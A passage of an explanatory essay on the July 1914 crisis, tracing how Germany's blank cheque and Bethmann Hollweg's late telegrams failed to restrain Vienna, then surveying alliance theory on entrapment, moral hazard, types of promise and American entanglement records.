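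He also told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. He explained that Germany wanted to let Vienna achieve its aim without starting a world war or, if that war was unavoidable, to improve the conditions for fighting it. Berchtold could easily read this as advice on presentation. Wilhelm had wanted to stop the war with Serbia, but his chancellor had changed the message into a way for Vienna to continue the war at less risk.

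Wilhelm did not insist on his own idea either. When the tsar begged him on 29 July to stop Austria-Hungary from going too far, he complained in a marginal note that this amounted to an order to restrain his ally. He thought the effect of Austria-Hungary's successes in Serbia could be "calmly awaited".

### The night of 29 July

Late on 29 July a telegram arrived from Lichnowsky in London. Grey had warned him that Britain could not stand aside if France was drawn into the war. Berlin had hoped Britain would stay out, and within a few hours Bethmann Hollweg changed the tone of his messages to Vienna.

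At about three in the morning he sent Tschirschky two telegrams. In one he warned that Germany and Austria-Hungary would face four great powers without Italian or Romanian help, and that Germany would have to do most of the fighting. He urged Vienna to accept mediation and to satisfy the army's honour by occupying Belgrade. In the other he called Vienna's refusal to talk to St Petersburg a serious mistake. He wrote that Germany was ready to meet its obligations as an ally but would not let Vienna "drag us wantonly, and in disregard of our counsels, into a world-conflagration".

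This was the nearest he came to attaching a condition to the promise of 6 July. Taken literally, it meant that Germany would not fight if Vienna provoked a general war against German advice. But he confirmed the alliance in the same sentence, and he did not say whether Germany would still fight if Vienna refused the advice.

In private he was blunter, telling Jagow on 29 July that Germany was being towed along behind Vienna and that he wanted to end this even if people accused him of being lukewarm. He also wrote to Tschirschky that Vienna seemed to be hiding its plans in order "to secure in all cases German assistance". He saw the danger of unconditional support, but he marked these remarks as mainly for the ambassador's own information and told him only to advise Berchtold to avoid arousing suspicion.

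Historians have long wondered about Bethmann Hollweg's motives, and his telegrams suggest that he was trying both to save the peace and to shift the blame. On 29 July he wrote that Vienna must talk to Russia to prevent a general catastrophe "or in any case" to put Russia in the wrong. Still, Berlin's pressure on Vienna after Grey's warning was probably genuine. Bülow, who defended German policy, and Kautsky, who detested it, agree that Berlin was then trying to make Vienna give way.

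Tschirschky read the telegrams to Berchtold over lunch on 30 July. Berchtold listened, pale and silent, and said he would take the matter to Franz Joseph. His officials then explained that no answer could come before the next morning, because Tisza had to be consulted. That afternoon Franz Joseph, Berchtold and Conrad decided to continue the war with Serbia.

At nine in the evening Bethmann Hollweg tried once more to restrain Vienna. In telegram no. 200 he wrote that if Vienna refused everything while Britain restrained Russia, Vienna would show that it wanted war at any price. He told Tschirschky to press Grey's proposal on Berchtold, and on Tisza too if possible, but at twenty past eleven he suspended the order.

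Bethmann Hollweg drafted a telegram giving as his reason that the General Staff had told him Russian preparations required a quick decision. He did not send it. The explanation he sent instead cited a new message from the king of England. Kautsky thinks the draft gives the true reason, and that Bethmann Hollweg did not want to admit that soldiers had interfered in his diplomacy. Fritz Fischer and some others give more weight to the king's message, whose vague assurances could have revived German hopes that Britain would stay neutral. The draft seems better evidence, because Bethmann Hollweg had no obvious reason to invent a motive that embarrassed him.

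### Moltke or Bethmann Hollweg?

In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, an assessment of the political situation sent to the chancellor on 29 July, Moltke (1914) expected Austria-Hungary to respond to Russia's partial mobilisation by mobilising against Russia, making war between them inevitable. Germany would then have to support its ally, and France would support Russia. He thought only a miracle could prevent war, and complained that Germany's military position was getting worse every day.

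Moltke wanted Germany's mobilisation to begin soon, and he needed the Austro-Hungarian army facing Russia when it did. On 30 July he sent Conrad his own message, urging him to stand firm, mobilise against Russia at once and win Italy over with territory. He promised that Germany would mobilise too.

Conrad took the telegram to Berchtold on the morning of 31 July, while Vienna was still considering its answer to Bethmann Hollweg. In Conrad's memoirs, Berchtold asks who is in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann. He then says he had feared Germany was retreating, but now has the most reassuring statement possible from the responsible soldiers.

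Moltke's telegram probably changed less than the story suggests, though the story has become the standard illustration of German confusion. Berchtold and Conrad had provisionally agreed on general mobilisation the day before, and they had never intended to stop the war with Serbia. But the telegram removed their fear that Germany might desert them, just when Bethmann Hollweg's warnings had made that fear seem reasonable.

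Vienna also had an earlier reason to discount Bethmann Hollweg's advice. On 27 July Szögyény reported that Jagow had told him in confidence that Germany would pass on British proposals only to please London, and was decidedly against Vienna considering them. Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg later insisted the report could not be right, and German scholars blamed Szögyény's age. But Kautsky points out that Bethmann Hollweg gave Tschirschky much the same reasoning that day, writing that Germany could not reject every proposal because it had to appear to have been forced into war. Bülow accepts that Berchtold apparently applied Jagow's warning to a proposal that Bethmann Hollweg had put forward for consideration. Berchtold had heard that such messages were a formality, so he could not easily tell when one was serious.

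The ministers met in Vienna on 31 July. Berchtold proposed to answer the British courteously without accepting the substance of their proposal. He said that occupying Belgrade alone would gain the monarchy nothing, even if Russia agreed to it. Tisza, who had opposed war three weeks earlier, supported him. The ministers would accept mediation in principle, provided the campaign in Serbia continued and Russia stopped mobilising. The reply did not reach Berlin until 1 August, and nobody told the Germans what Berchtold thought of their plan for Belgrade. Franz Joseph had meanwhile telegraphed Wilhelm that Russian threats could not disturb the Austro-Hungarian army's action against Serbia.

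Bülow argues that German mediation had nearly succeeded and that the Russian general mobilisation ruined it. Vienna and St Petersburg had resumed their talks on friendly terms on 30 July, but Bülow's own account of the council of 31 July makes a settlement hard to imagine. Vienna was willing to discuss Serbia only if it could go on fighting there, which Russia had mobilised to prevent.

### Why the promise held

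Mulligan writes that Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm tried to amend the blank cheque in late July and failed. They had seen Germany successfully withdraw its support for Austria-Hungary in 1912. In an interview with Cambridge Blog, John Röhl dates the British warning to 8 December that year and the German withdrawal to 11 December. Three days were enough to reverse course because Austria-Hungary had not yet gone to war.

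By the time Berlin applied real pressure, Vienna had been at war for more than a day. When Bethmann Hollweg suggested the Serbian reply as a basis for talks, Berchtold said it might have been acceptable before hostilities began, but Austria's conditions would now be different. The obstacle was more political than military. Austro-Hungarian guns had shelled Belgrade, but the invasion had not begun and the army could still have stopped. To stop it, Berchtold would have had to publicly abandon a war he had just declared.

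An explicit German threat to stay out of the war might have restrained Vienna. But Bethmann Hollweg had given the promise in order to keep Austria-Hungary as an ally, and deserting it while Russia was mobilising would have been the surest way to lose it. Germany would also have lost the army that was supposed to hold off the Russians. As a general war came closer, Germany needed Austria-Hungary more, so Vienna had less reason to fear German displeasure.

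The German war plan then left no more time for diplomacy. Moltke intended to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation reduced his chances of success. German troops also had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilising, so German mobilisation meant war almost at once, whereas the other armies could mobilise and wait. On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers that control was lost and "the stone is set rolling".

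News of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin around noon on 31 July. That night Pourtalès, the German ambassador, gave Russia twelve hours to stop all measures against both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Germany did not ask Austria-Hungary to stop anything. It plainly told the French government, but not the Russians, that German mobilisation meant war. On the afternoon of 1 August the tsar accepted that Germany would mobilise and asked for a guarantee that the two governments could keep talking. The German declaration of war was already on its way to St Petersburg. At half past ten that evening, hours after Pourtalès had delivered the declaration, Berlin sent another telegram in which Wilhelm asked the tsar to keep his troops from crossing the border.

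Wilhelm made one more attempt to limit the war on 1 August. After a misleading report from London suggested that France might stay neutral, he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke said this could not be done. Germany's promise about Serbia had thus committed it to attacking France through Belgium, which also brought Britain into the war.

In February 1918 Bethmann Hollweg admitted to Conrad Haussmann that Germany bore a large part of the blame. Jarausch quotes him as saying that the country's circumstances had forced it into "a policy of utmost risk", and that the risk had grown each time it repeated the policy, from Morocco to Bosnia and beyond.

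### Conrad's reserve army

Even after the war became general, Austria-Hungary first pursued the war it had wanted, against Serbia. Conrad had divided his army into three parts. The largest would face Russia in Galicia, and the smallest would guard the Serbian border. The third, a reserve of about twelve divisions built around the Second Army, would help crush Serbia if it fought alone, or go to Galicia if Russia joined in.

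According to Rauchensteiner, Conrad could still redirect the trains without much loss of time until the fifth day of mobilisation, the limit he had given the ministers on 7 July. Mobilisation against Serbia began on 28 July, so he had until about 1 August. He knew of Russia's partial mobilisation well before then and of its general mobilisation by 31 July, but he still let the reserve travel south.

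On 31 July Wilhelm asked Franz Joseph to send his main forces against Russia and not to divide them by attacking Serbia at the same time. He called Serbia's role in the war quite secondary. Germany was now asking Vienna to postpone the campaign it had promised to support. By then Conrad's railway staff were warning him that turning the trains around would cause chaos. Conrad let the Second Army finish its journey to the Serbian frontier and planned to send it on to Galicia from there.

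Conrad later blamed the railways, and the technical problem was real. But he had spent years asking for a war with Serbia, and he probably waited partly because he did not want to give it up.

The Second Army was of little use on either front in August. Most of it stood on the Serbian border and took little part in the invasion, which the Serbs had defeated by 24 August. It began moving north on about 18 August, and much of it reached Galicia after the fighting there had started. The Russians took Lemberg, the provincial capital, in early September. By mid-September, well over 300,000 Austro-Hungarian soldiers had been killed, wounded or captured in Galicia.

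Another twelve divisions on time might not have changed the result, because the Russians had a large advantage in numbers. Germany also disappointed its ally, as Conrad had counted on a German attack from East Prussia into Russian Poland that never came. Most of the German army was in the west, but from the autumn Germany had to send more and more troops east to help.

### Who paid

About 2 million German soldiers died in the war. Estimates for Austria-Hungary are less certain, partly because the state that kept the records broke up, but most lie between 1.1 and 1.5 million. These deaths equalled about 3.1 per cent of Germany's 1913 population and between 2.2 and 3 per cent of Austria-Hungary's. Although the war began over Austria-Hungary's quarrel, Germany lost more soldiers than its ally, and probably a larger share of its population.

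Politically, Austria-Hungary fared worse, ceasing to exist in the autumn of 1918 when its peoples set up their own states or joined neighbouring ones. Franz Joseph had died in 1916, and his successor, Karl, gave up any part in government on 11 November 1918. Hungary lost about two thirds of its territory, including Transylvania, which went to Romania, as Tisza had feared.

Germany survived as a state, but Wilhelm fled to the Netherlands in November 1918 and a republic replaced the empire. The Treaty of Versailles took about an eighth of the country's European territory, limited its army to 100,000 men and required it to pay reparations. Serbia suffered terribly under invasion and occupation but ended the war on the winning side. Bosnia joined it in a new South Slav kingdom, under the Serbian dynasty that Stürgkh had suggested removing.

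## How does a promise of support move risk from the ally to its backer?

A promise of support moves risk when the ally decides how hard to press a quarrel and the backer shares the losses if it becomes a war. The ally weighs its whole gain against only part of the losses, so it may take chances that are bad for the two states together. Political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, often with 1914 as their main example. They disagree about how dangerous such promises are, because a promise that makes an ally bolder can also make a rival more careful.

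### Abandonment or entrapment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gives the standard account in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Whenever an ally gets into a dispute, a state must choose how far to support it. Support makes the ally less likely to desert the state later, but the ally may grow bolder and drag the state into a war. The state is safer from the ally's wars if it holds back, but it may lose the ally.

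Snyder argues that a government deters an opponent by threatening to use force, but restrains an ally by threatening not to. The two aims conflict because a firm, explicit commitment to the ally does most to deter the opponent, while a weak or ambiguous one gives the backer more power over the ally.

Dependence is probably the most important of several factors in whether a state backs its ally. A state that badly needs its ally fears losing it and supports it more readily. Bethmann Hollweg leaned towards support because he thought Austria-Hungary was Germany's last important ally.

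A state may also have a strategic interest in keeping its ally's territory and army out of a rival's hands. Snyder points out that the stronger partner usually needs less direct help but has more of this strategic interest. Germany could hold its own against Russia, so Vienna had little reason to worry about Germany's survival. Germany had more reason to worry about Austria-Hungary's survival. This gave Austria-Hungary leverage over its stronger ally.

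A vaguely worded treaty also gives an ally more reason to fear abandonment, so it wants more reassurance in a crisis. The Dual Alliance did not cover an attack on Serbia, so Vienna had to ask for Germany's support. A backer that let its ally down last time takes a greater risk by refusing again, and Germany had withdrawn its support in 1912. In July 1914, all four considerations pushed Berlin towards supporting Vienna.

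According to *How to entrap your protector*, a study of the Crimean War, a client with an informal promise of support is most likely to entrap its patron when the client's allegiance matters in a rivalry between great powers and the patron's commitment has no clear cut-off point. The blank cheque fits both conditions.

### Snyder's reading of 1904 to 1914

Snyder applied his theory to the decade before the war, when each crisis made the great powers more anxious about their allies. France tightened its alliance with Russia by promising more, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. Snyder's explanation is that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but needed Britain less than Britain needed France.

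Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that the tightening of the Entente frightened Germany, but he did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would desert him if he tried. In July 1914 he avoided a clear commitment. Snyder describes him as trying to restrain his allies without alienating them and, at the same time, to deter Germany without provoking it. Mixed signals can in principle achieve more than plain support or refusal, but they can also fail worse, especially in conditions like those of 1914. Historians disagree about whether a clear British position would have prevented the war. Luigi Albertini thought it would have, but A. J. P. Taylor did not.

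*Alliance politics*, Snyder's 1997 book on alliances between 1879 and 1914, examines twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies. In his theory, a state with good alternatives to an alliance can get more of what it wants from its partner. It will press for a flexible treaty if it mainly fears entrapment, and for a firm one if it mainly fears abandonment. Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany had no alternative to Austria-Hungary. But Austria-Hungary had no good alternative to Germany either, so Germany could probably have asked for more than it did.

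Snyder's 1984 article has two limits as a guide to July 1914. For simplicity, he treats each state as a single rational actor, but the German chancellor urged Vienna to negotiate while the German chief of staff urged it to mobilise. He also notes Fischer's view that Germany wanted the war. If Fischer was right, Germany was less a victim of entrapment than the theory implies.

### Why allies of similar weight get chained together

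*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Jack Snyder, 1990), the most influential theory of 1914 as an alliance failure, starts from an argument by the theorist Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argued that in a world of several roughly equal powers, a state's safety depends on its allies' survival. It therefore cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to sit out the war, because the ally's defeat would cripple it too. As Waltz put it, "If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow." A superpower with small allies has less to fear, since it can survive without them.

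But Waltz also thought that such a world encourages the opposite mistake, in which each state leaves the fighting to others, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder argue that the same kind of system produced such different behaviour because leaders before 1914 believed attackers had the advantage, while leaders in the 1930s believed defenders had it. A state must join in at once and with full strength if its ally may collapse within weeks, but it can wait if the ally can hold out for years. Both generations of leaders were largely wrong about the military facts.

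Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary was partly the result of its own war plan. The elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, had planned to stay on the defensive against France and make a limited attack on Russia. Under that plan, a war in eastern Europe might have stayed there. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief of staff in 1891, thought that France would overrun the western defences, so he planned to defeat France first. This left few German troops facing Russia, so Germany had to rely more on the Austro-Hungarian army.

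Russia had given France only lukewarm support against Germany in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, so French leaders decided to tighten the alliance at almost any cost. In 1912 Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Some French officials even thought it desirable for a war to start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part. Bethmann Hollweg likewise saw an advantage in a war that began with Serbia, because Austria-Hungary would be sure to fight.

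The events of December 1912 weaken this theory. Germany had much the same war plan and need for Austria-Hungary as in 1914, but it withdrew its support and Austria-Hungary did not attack. Germany was thus less tightly bound to its ally than Waltz suggested, at least until the ally had gone to war. Christensen and Snyder concede that their predictions are only probabilistic. Their argument seems strongest for the last days of July 1914, when Bethmann Hollweg could no longer credibly threaten to stay out, and weaker for 6 July, when he still had a choice.

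### A small model with invented numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how the transfer of risk works. The numbers below are invented and do not estimate anything about 1914.

Suppose a client can take a hard line against a neighbour. This gains the client G = 10 and its patron B = 2. With probability p it also sets off a wider war that costs the two allies C = 100 in all. The patron has promised to fight, and it bears a share s = 0.6 of that cost, so a war costs the patron 60 and the client 40. Each side judges the hard line by its own gain minus its own expected loss:

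- The client gains if 10 is more than 40p, so it acts whenever p is below G/((1−s)C) = 0.25.
- The two allies together gain if 12 is more than 100p, so p must be below (G+B)/C = 0.12.
- The patron gains if 2 is more than 60p, so p must be below B/(sC), or about 0.033.

| Chance of a wider war | Client's expected result | Patron's expected result | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +9.2 | +0.8 | +10.0 |
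| 8% | +6.8 | −2.8 | +4.0 |
| 20% | +2.0 | −10.0 | −8.0 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −16.0 | −18.0 |

When the risk is between 12 and 25 per cent, the hard line is a bad bet for the alliance, but the client takes it anyway because the patron would bear most of the losses. At a 20 per cent risk, the client expects to gain 2 and the patron expects to lose 10. The client need not be irrational or ill-disposed towards its patron to act this way.

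The problem is milder when the risk is between 3.3 and 12 per cent. The hard line then benefits the two allies jointly but hurts the patron, so the client could compensate the patron and still come out ahead. At a 20 per cent risk, the client could not compensate the patron and still gain from the hard line, but the patron could offer the client something worth more than 2 to give it up. A patron that has promised unconditional support can still make such an offer, but it has given up the easiest way to persuade the client, which is to refuse support.

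The more of the loss the patron bears, the more risk the client will accept. If the client had to bear the whole 100, it would act only when p was below 0.10. If the patron bore 90 per cent, the client would break even when war was certain. The two allies' interests match exactly when the patron's share of the loss equals its share of the gain, here 2/12, or about 17 per cent. The client's threshold, the patron's and their joint threshold are then all 0.12. A patron with little to gain from its client's quarrel therefore has good reason to limit how much of the loss it will bear.

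In the model, the client and patron keep their gains even if war follows, which favours the hard line. If war wiped out those gains, the three thresholds would fall to 0.20, about 0.107 and about 0.032, and the gap would narrow but remain.

The model does not describe July 1914, although its share of 0.6 happens to be close to Germany's share of the two empires' military deaths. Austria-Hungary ceased to exist, so it did not escape the worst of the loss. If its ministers had counted the end of the monarchy as a loss of 400 to themselves, they would have acted only when p was below 0.025, and they thought the risk of a European war was far higher than that. Moral hazard can explain why German support made them bolder, but to explain why they accepted so large a risk, we also have to suppose that they overrated their chances in a war or thought the monarchy would decay without one.

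### Why would a patron agree?

In the model so far, a patron would refuse to back the hard line at almost any serious risk of war. Glenn Snyder's dilemma adds the fear of abandonment. Suppose the patron values the alliance at 40 and thinks a refusal would raise the chance of losing it by 25 percentage points. Refusal then carries an expected loss of 10, so the patron will support the hard line as long as p is below (2+10)/60, or 0.20, compared with about 0.033 without that fear.

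This may be sensible if the fear is well founded. But the result depends heavily on how much a refusal would raise the chance of losing the ally, which the patron can only guess. If the true increase is just 5 percentage points, the limit falls to about 0.067. Berlin seems to have overestimated this danger, since Austria-Hungary had no obvious alternative ally.

The belief that war is coming anyway has a similar effect. Suppose the patron thinks there is an even chance of a later war that would bring it a loss of 80, and that a war now would prevent it. Fighting now brings a loss of 60 but avoids an expected loss of 40, so the patron counts the net loss as 20. Its limit, leaving abandonment aside, rises from about 0.033 to 0.10, and the client does not need to trick it into taking risks.

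Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, ask why a government would fight a war it did not want when it can always break its word. One answer in the literature is that, when war comes, the government values saving the alliance more than staying out. A related answer is that it wants to stop its ally from joining another camp. In both cases, the patron would rather have avoided the war but fights once it has started, and a client that foresees this can discount the patron's warnings. Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams of 30 July had this weakness, because Vienna had reason to think that Germany would fight anyway.

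*Ally provocateur* also counts a case as entrapment only if the client starts a war, so hard bargaining is not enough. Amy Yuen argued in 2009 that outside support may mainly lead a state to demand more in negotiations, with little effect on the chance of fighting, because the other side can adjust its offers. Serbia's retreat from Albania in October 1913 roughly fits this pattern, but July 1914 does not, because most of Vienna's ministers had already decided that another diplomatic success would be worthless.

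### When the promise lowers the risk

The model does not yet include the best argument for a promise, which is that it may frighten the adversary's friends and so lower p, the risk of a wider war. Suppose the hard line would carry a 30 per cent risk of a wider war without a promise, and the client would bear the full loss of 100. The client would then accept a risk of at most 10 per cent, so it does not take the hard line. The patron now promises support.

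If the promise cuts the risk to 2 per cent, the client acts and everyone in the alliance gains. If it cuts the risk to 8 per cent, the alliance as a whole gains, but the patron loses unless the client compensates it. If it cuts the risk only to 20 per cent, the client still acts, and the patron expects to lose 10.

In the 20 per cent case, the promise raises the risk of a wider war from this source from zero to 20 per cent, because without it the client would not have taken the hard line at all. This is easy to miss, since a supporter of the promise could truthfully say that it made the hard line a third less dangerous. German leaders argued that firm support would keep Russia quiet. Even if they were partly right, they also needed to ask how Austria-Hungary would act when the risk was lower but still serious.

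A promise is easier to justify when a rival might attack the client without provocation. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 10 per cent, and the patron would lose 30 from the client's defeat even if it stayed out of the war. Its expected loss is 3. With a promise of support, the chance of attack falls to 2 per cent, but the patron would have to fight and would lose 60. The promise therefore reduces its expected loss from 3 to 1.2.

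If the promise covers only an attack by the rival, the patron can keep this benefit while the client stays quiet. If it also covers whatever the client chooses to do, the client may take its hard line at a 20 per cent risk, which means an expected loss of 10 for the patron. If the two dangers are treated as separate, the patron is now worse off by 8.2, so in this example support is wise only if it is conditional.

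A promise may even raise p. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, warned that an enemy who expects an attack has more reason to strike first, so deterrence also needs reassurance. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, quotes his point that a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only with the implied assurance, "And if you stop I won't."

### Keeping the ally unsure

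A patron can also restrain its client by leaving it unsure of support. In the model, a client that is sure of help acts when p is below 0.25. If it thinks help is only 50 per cent likely, it expects to lose 70 in a war and acts only when p is below about 0.14. To lower that limit to 0.12, where the client's choice suits the alliance as a whole, the patron must make the client believe help is only about 28 per cent likely.

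But if a rival hears that the backer's support is in doubt, it will be less afraid. Ideally, the backer would sound firm to the rival and doubtful to the ally, though Glenn Snyder points out that diplomatic secrets leak too easily for a government to keep this up for long.

Benson defends ambiguity in *Constructing International Security* (2012), arguing that many governments deliberately make vague promises because an ally certain of help would become too aggressive. In its 1954 treaty with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, the United States promised to defend Taiwan but left its commitment to the small islands near the mainland in doubt. American officials worried that the Nationalists could use those islands to start a war with Communist China. Skirmishes there were also constant, so the United States would have found it hard to tell who had started a fight.

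If a patron can tell who starts a war, it can make its help conditional on an attack by the other side. An ambiguous promise is more useful when the patron cannot tell who started the war. In July 1914, German leaders knew that Austria-Hungary would be the one to attack Serbia, so Germany could have set a condition and checked whether Vienna had kept it.

### Five kinds of promise

Scholars used to divide alliances into offensive and defensive ones. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, found these categories too broad. He proposed classifying alliances by whether the allies want to deter an adversary from changing the status quo or compel it to accept a change, and by whether their promise of help depends on a specific event. He made a separate group for deterrent promises that let the allies decline to help even after that event.

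| Type of promise | When the allies must help | Example | Number, 1816–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | In any war, whoever starts it | Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy, 1939 | 33 |
| Conditional compellent | If the target refuses a stated demand | Britain and France, 1832, demanding that Dutch troops leave Belgium | 19 |
| Unconditional deterrent | Against a threat to the status quo, even if the ally strikes first | Britain and Poland, 1939 | 64 |
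| Conditional deterrent | If an outsider attacks the ally | The main clause of the Dual Alliance, 1879 | 139 |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Possibly; the allies keep some discretion | Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, 1882 | 64 |

Benson puts the Triple Alliance in the last group because it covered only unprovoked attacks. Each ally could decide for itself whether its partner had provoked the war. Italy could therefore decline to fight, an option Germany gave up on 6 July.

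The blank cheque is harder to classify, partly because Benson classifies treaties and this was an oral assurance. With respect to Serbia, it looks like an unconditional compellent promise. Austria-Hungary wanted to change the status quo by making Serbia smaller or dependent, and Germany promised to help even if Austria-Hungary started the war. The demands in the ultimatum don't seem to make the promise conditional, because German support never depended on Serbia's refusing them and Germany had not seen the text when it made the promise.

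Some Austrian leaders believed they were defending the monarchy against Serbian agitation, which would make Germany's promise an unconditional deterrent one. The plans to hand Serbian land to Serbia's neighbours fit badly with that view. Even if it were correct, an unconditional deterrent promise in Benson's scheme does not oblige an ally to help with an attempt to change the status quo.

Germany also wanted to deter Russia, so the same promise had to support an attack on Serbia and discourage Russia from responding to it. In effect, Germany had replaced the most cautious part of its 1879 treaty with something close to the riskiest type of commitment in the table.

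Benson, Bentley and Ray suggest that a government may give an unconditional promise to an ally that wants to change the status quo because it considers the outside threat urgent, cares enough about the ally's aims to accept the danger, or misjudges what the ally wants. The last explanation does not fit Bethmann Hollweg very well, because he knew that Vienna was considering war and seems to have accepted the danger.

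### Can a bolder ally keep the peace?

Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that moral hazard can also be what makes an alliance deter attack. They compare an alliance to an insurance contract: just as an insured driver may take less care, a state promised aid may fight when it would otherwise have given in. A potential attacker that knows this may leave the state alone.

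Their model has a challenger and two possible targets, which agree beforehand how much each will help the other in a war. A crisis then sets the challenger against one of the targets. The challenger can leave things as they are or make a threat. If it does, the target can give up what is in dispute or fight. Only the target knows how much a war would harm it.

In another invented example, everything the target holds is worth 1, and giving in would lose it 0.5. In a war, the challenger has a 30 per cent chance of taking everything, and its cost of fighting is 0.4. The target's own cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and aid from its ally offsets part of that cost. The target fights if war would leave it better off than giving in, which is true when its cost is below 0.2 plus the aid.

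| Aid from the ally | Chance that the target would fight | Challenger's expected gain from a threat | Chance of war in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +0.38 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 50% | +0.20 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 90% | −0.04 | 0% |

If the backer promises a little aid, the target resists more often but the challenger still finds it worthwhile to threaten, so war becomes more likely. If the backer promises a lot, the target is so likely to fight that the challenger makes no threat, and the backer never has to deliver the aid. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay call this saving a "deterrence surplus". In this case a limited promise is the worst choice, contrary to the usual advice to limit a promise for fear of entrapment.

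The result depends on war leaving the challenger worse off. If war reduced the challenger's payoff by only 0.2 in this example, it would gain 0.1 on average even from fighting a target certain to resist. It would make its threat whatever the allies had agreed, and an aid promise of 0.7 would raise the chance of war from 20 to 90 per cent. In the basic model, two targets that both face such a challenger do better without an alliance. In an extension where aid also improves the target's chance of winning, an alliance can still be worthwhile if that improvement outweighs the alliance's disadvantages.

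When a promise can protect only one of two allies, that ally has a reason to offer the other something extra for joining. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay apply this to the Franco-Russian alliance of the 1890s. They argue that the alliance alone was enough to deter Germany from attacking Russia, but France remained in danger. Russia therefore promised France 700,000 to 800,000 troops against Germany, although France seemed to need the alliance more. This reading of one treaty is plausible, though it does not test the model, and it helps to explain why the partner in greater danger does not always get the worse terms.

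### Did the insurance argument fit July 1914?

The insurance argument depends on several assumptions. The challenger makes the threat, and the ally with the promise only decides whether to resist. The allies settle their terms before the crisis. Everyone concerned believes the promise, an assumption Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay state outright in an earlier draft. The challenger can also avoid war by leaving things as they are.

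Austria-Hungary was the challenger in the quarrel with Serbia, so Germany was insuring the state that made the threat. The model doesn't include a promise of that kind. Serbia, with Russia as its backer, came closest to being the insured target. A firm and early Russian promise might have deterred Vienna, but German support made Vienna less afraid of Russia.

One could instead treat Russia as the challenger and Austria-Hungary as its target. This comes closer to Berlin's hopes, because German support was supposed to make Austria-Hungary bolder and deter Russia from intervening. But if Russia did nothing, it stood to lose Serbia and much of its influence in the Balkans. It also had no assurance that restraint would preserve its position, since Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia demands it expected to be refused and would not let Russia negotiate a settlement.

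Germany also hid the assurance of 6 July and pretended that the ultimatum had surprised it, though a promise can deter only those who know or suspect that it exists. The secrecy may have mattered less than this suggests, because Russian ministers suspected by 24 July that Germany was behind Vienna, and Russia had known about the Dual Alliance for decades. Russia already had to expect war with Germany if it attacked Austria-Hungary. The blank cheque therefore added little to Russia's fear of Germany, but it assured Vienna of German help even in a war that Austria-Hungary had started. In the simple model, it made the client act without doing much to lower p.

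A public promise in July 1914 would have given the other powers more time to react and might have led Britain to warn Berlin sooner, but it would also have made backing down more embarrassing for Germany. Unless Vienna had also softened its demands, Russia would still have had to choose between fighting and leaving Serbia to Austria-Hungary. Russia had stayed out when Wilhelm openly supported Austria-Hungary in October 1913, but Vienna's demand then was one that Russia could accept.

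## How often are great powers dragged into war by allies, and which terms prevent it?

Researchers have found very few wars in which an ally dragged in an unwilling great power, and none in which that power was the United States. But the United States has usually avoided promises like the one Germany gave in July 1914, so its record is better evidence about conditional promises than about blank cheques.

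### Entanglement and entrapment

The number of cases depends on what one counts. In *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011), Tongfi Kim distinguished entanglement from entrapment, and many scholars now accept the distinction. Rubin quotes his definitions in *High, Dry and Allied* (2026). Entanglement happens when an alliance compels a state to help its ally in a costly and unprofitable undertaking. Entrapment is a worse form of entanglement, in which the ally causes the trouble through a risky or offensive policy that the alliance agreement did not cover.

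If Russia had attacked Austria-Hungary without provocation in 1890, the Dual Alliance would have obliged Germany to fight, even if the war was inconvenient. Germany had accepted this risk of entanglement in return for Austro-Hungarian help. Kim argues that the benefits of an alliance always come with some risk of entanglement but need not come with a risk of entrapment.

Entrapment is also hard to prove. A government that goes to war nearly always has some interest of its own at stake, and usually gives that as its reason. A researcher has to work out what the government would have done if its ally had behaved differently.

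### The American record

*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examines how far formal alliance commitments drove American involvement in every US military conflict since 1948, when the country signed its first peacetime alliance. Over 65 years, in which the United States had more than 60 allies, Beckley found five episodes that looked like entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful, because American leaders had other reasons to get involved, limited their support, or had allies who urged caution.

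He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven more in which the United States broke a commitment or held an ally back from attacking others. He argues that American leaders have entered unwise wars mostly because they exaggerated threats and defined the national interest too broadly.

Five episodes in 65 years is a low number, but Vietnam, where about 58,000 Americans died, counts the same as a brief naval confrontation. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner calling Vietnam "a pretty big exception" to a supposedly robust finding. A patron should care about the size of the losses as well as the number of wars.

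Priebe, Rooney and colleagues reviewed the existing research for the American research institute RAND in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (2021). They concluded that entanglement was one cause among others of American involvement in the Korean and Vietnam wars, the fighting in Libya and two Taiwan Strait crises that did not become wars. In these cases, American leaders either wanted to protect their reputation for keeping promises or had come to treat an ally's interests as their own. But scholars have not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by an American commitment.

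Only Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait appear on both lists, partly because Beckley looked for the influence of formal alliances, and the United States had no alliance with South Korea when it went to war there in 1950. Since the lists differ so much, neither gives a reliable frequency.

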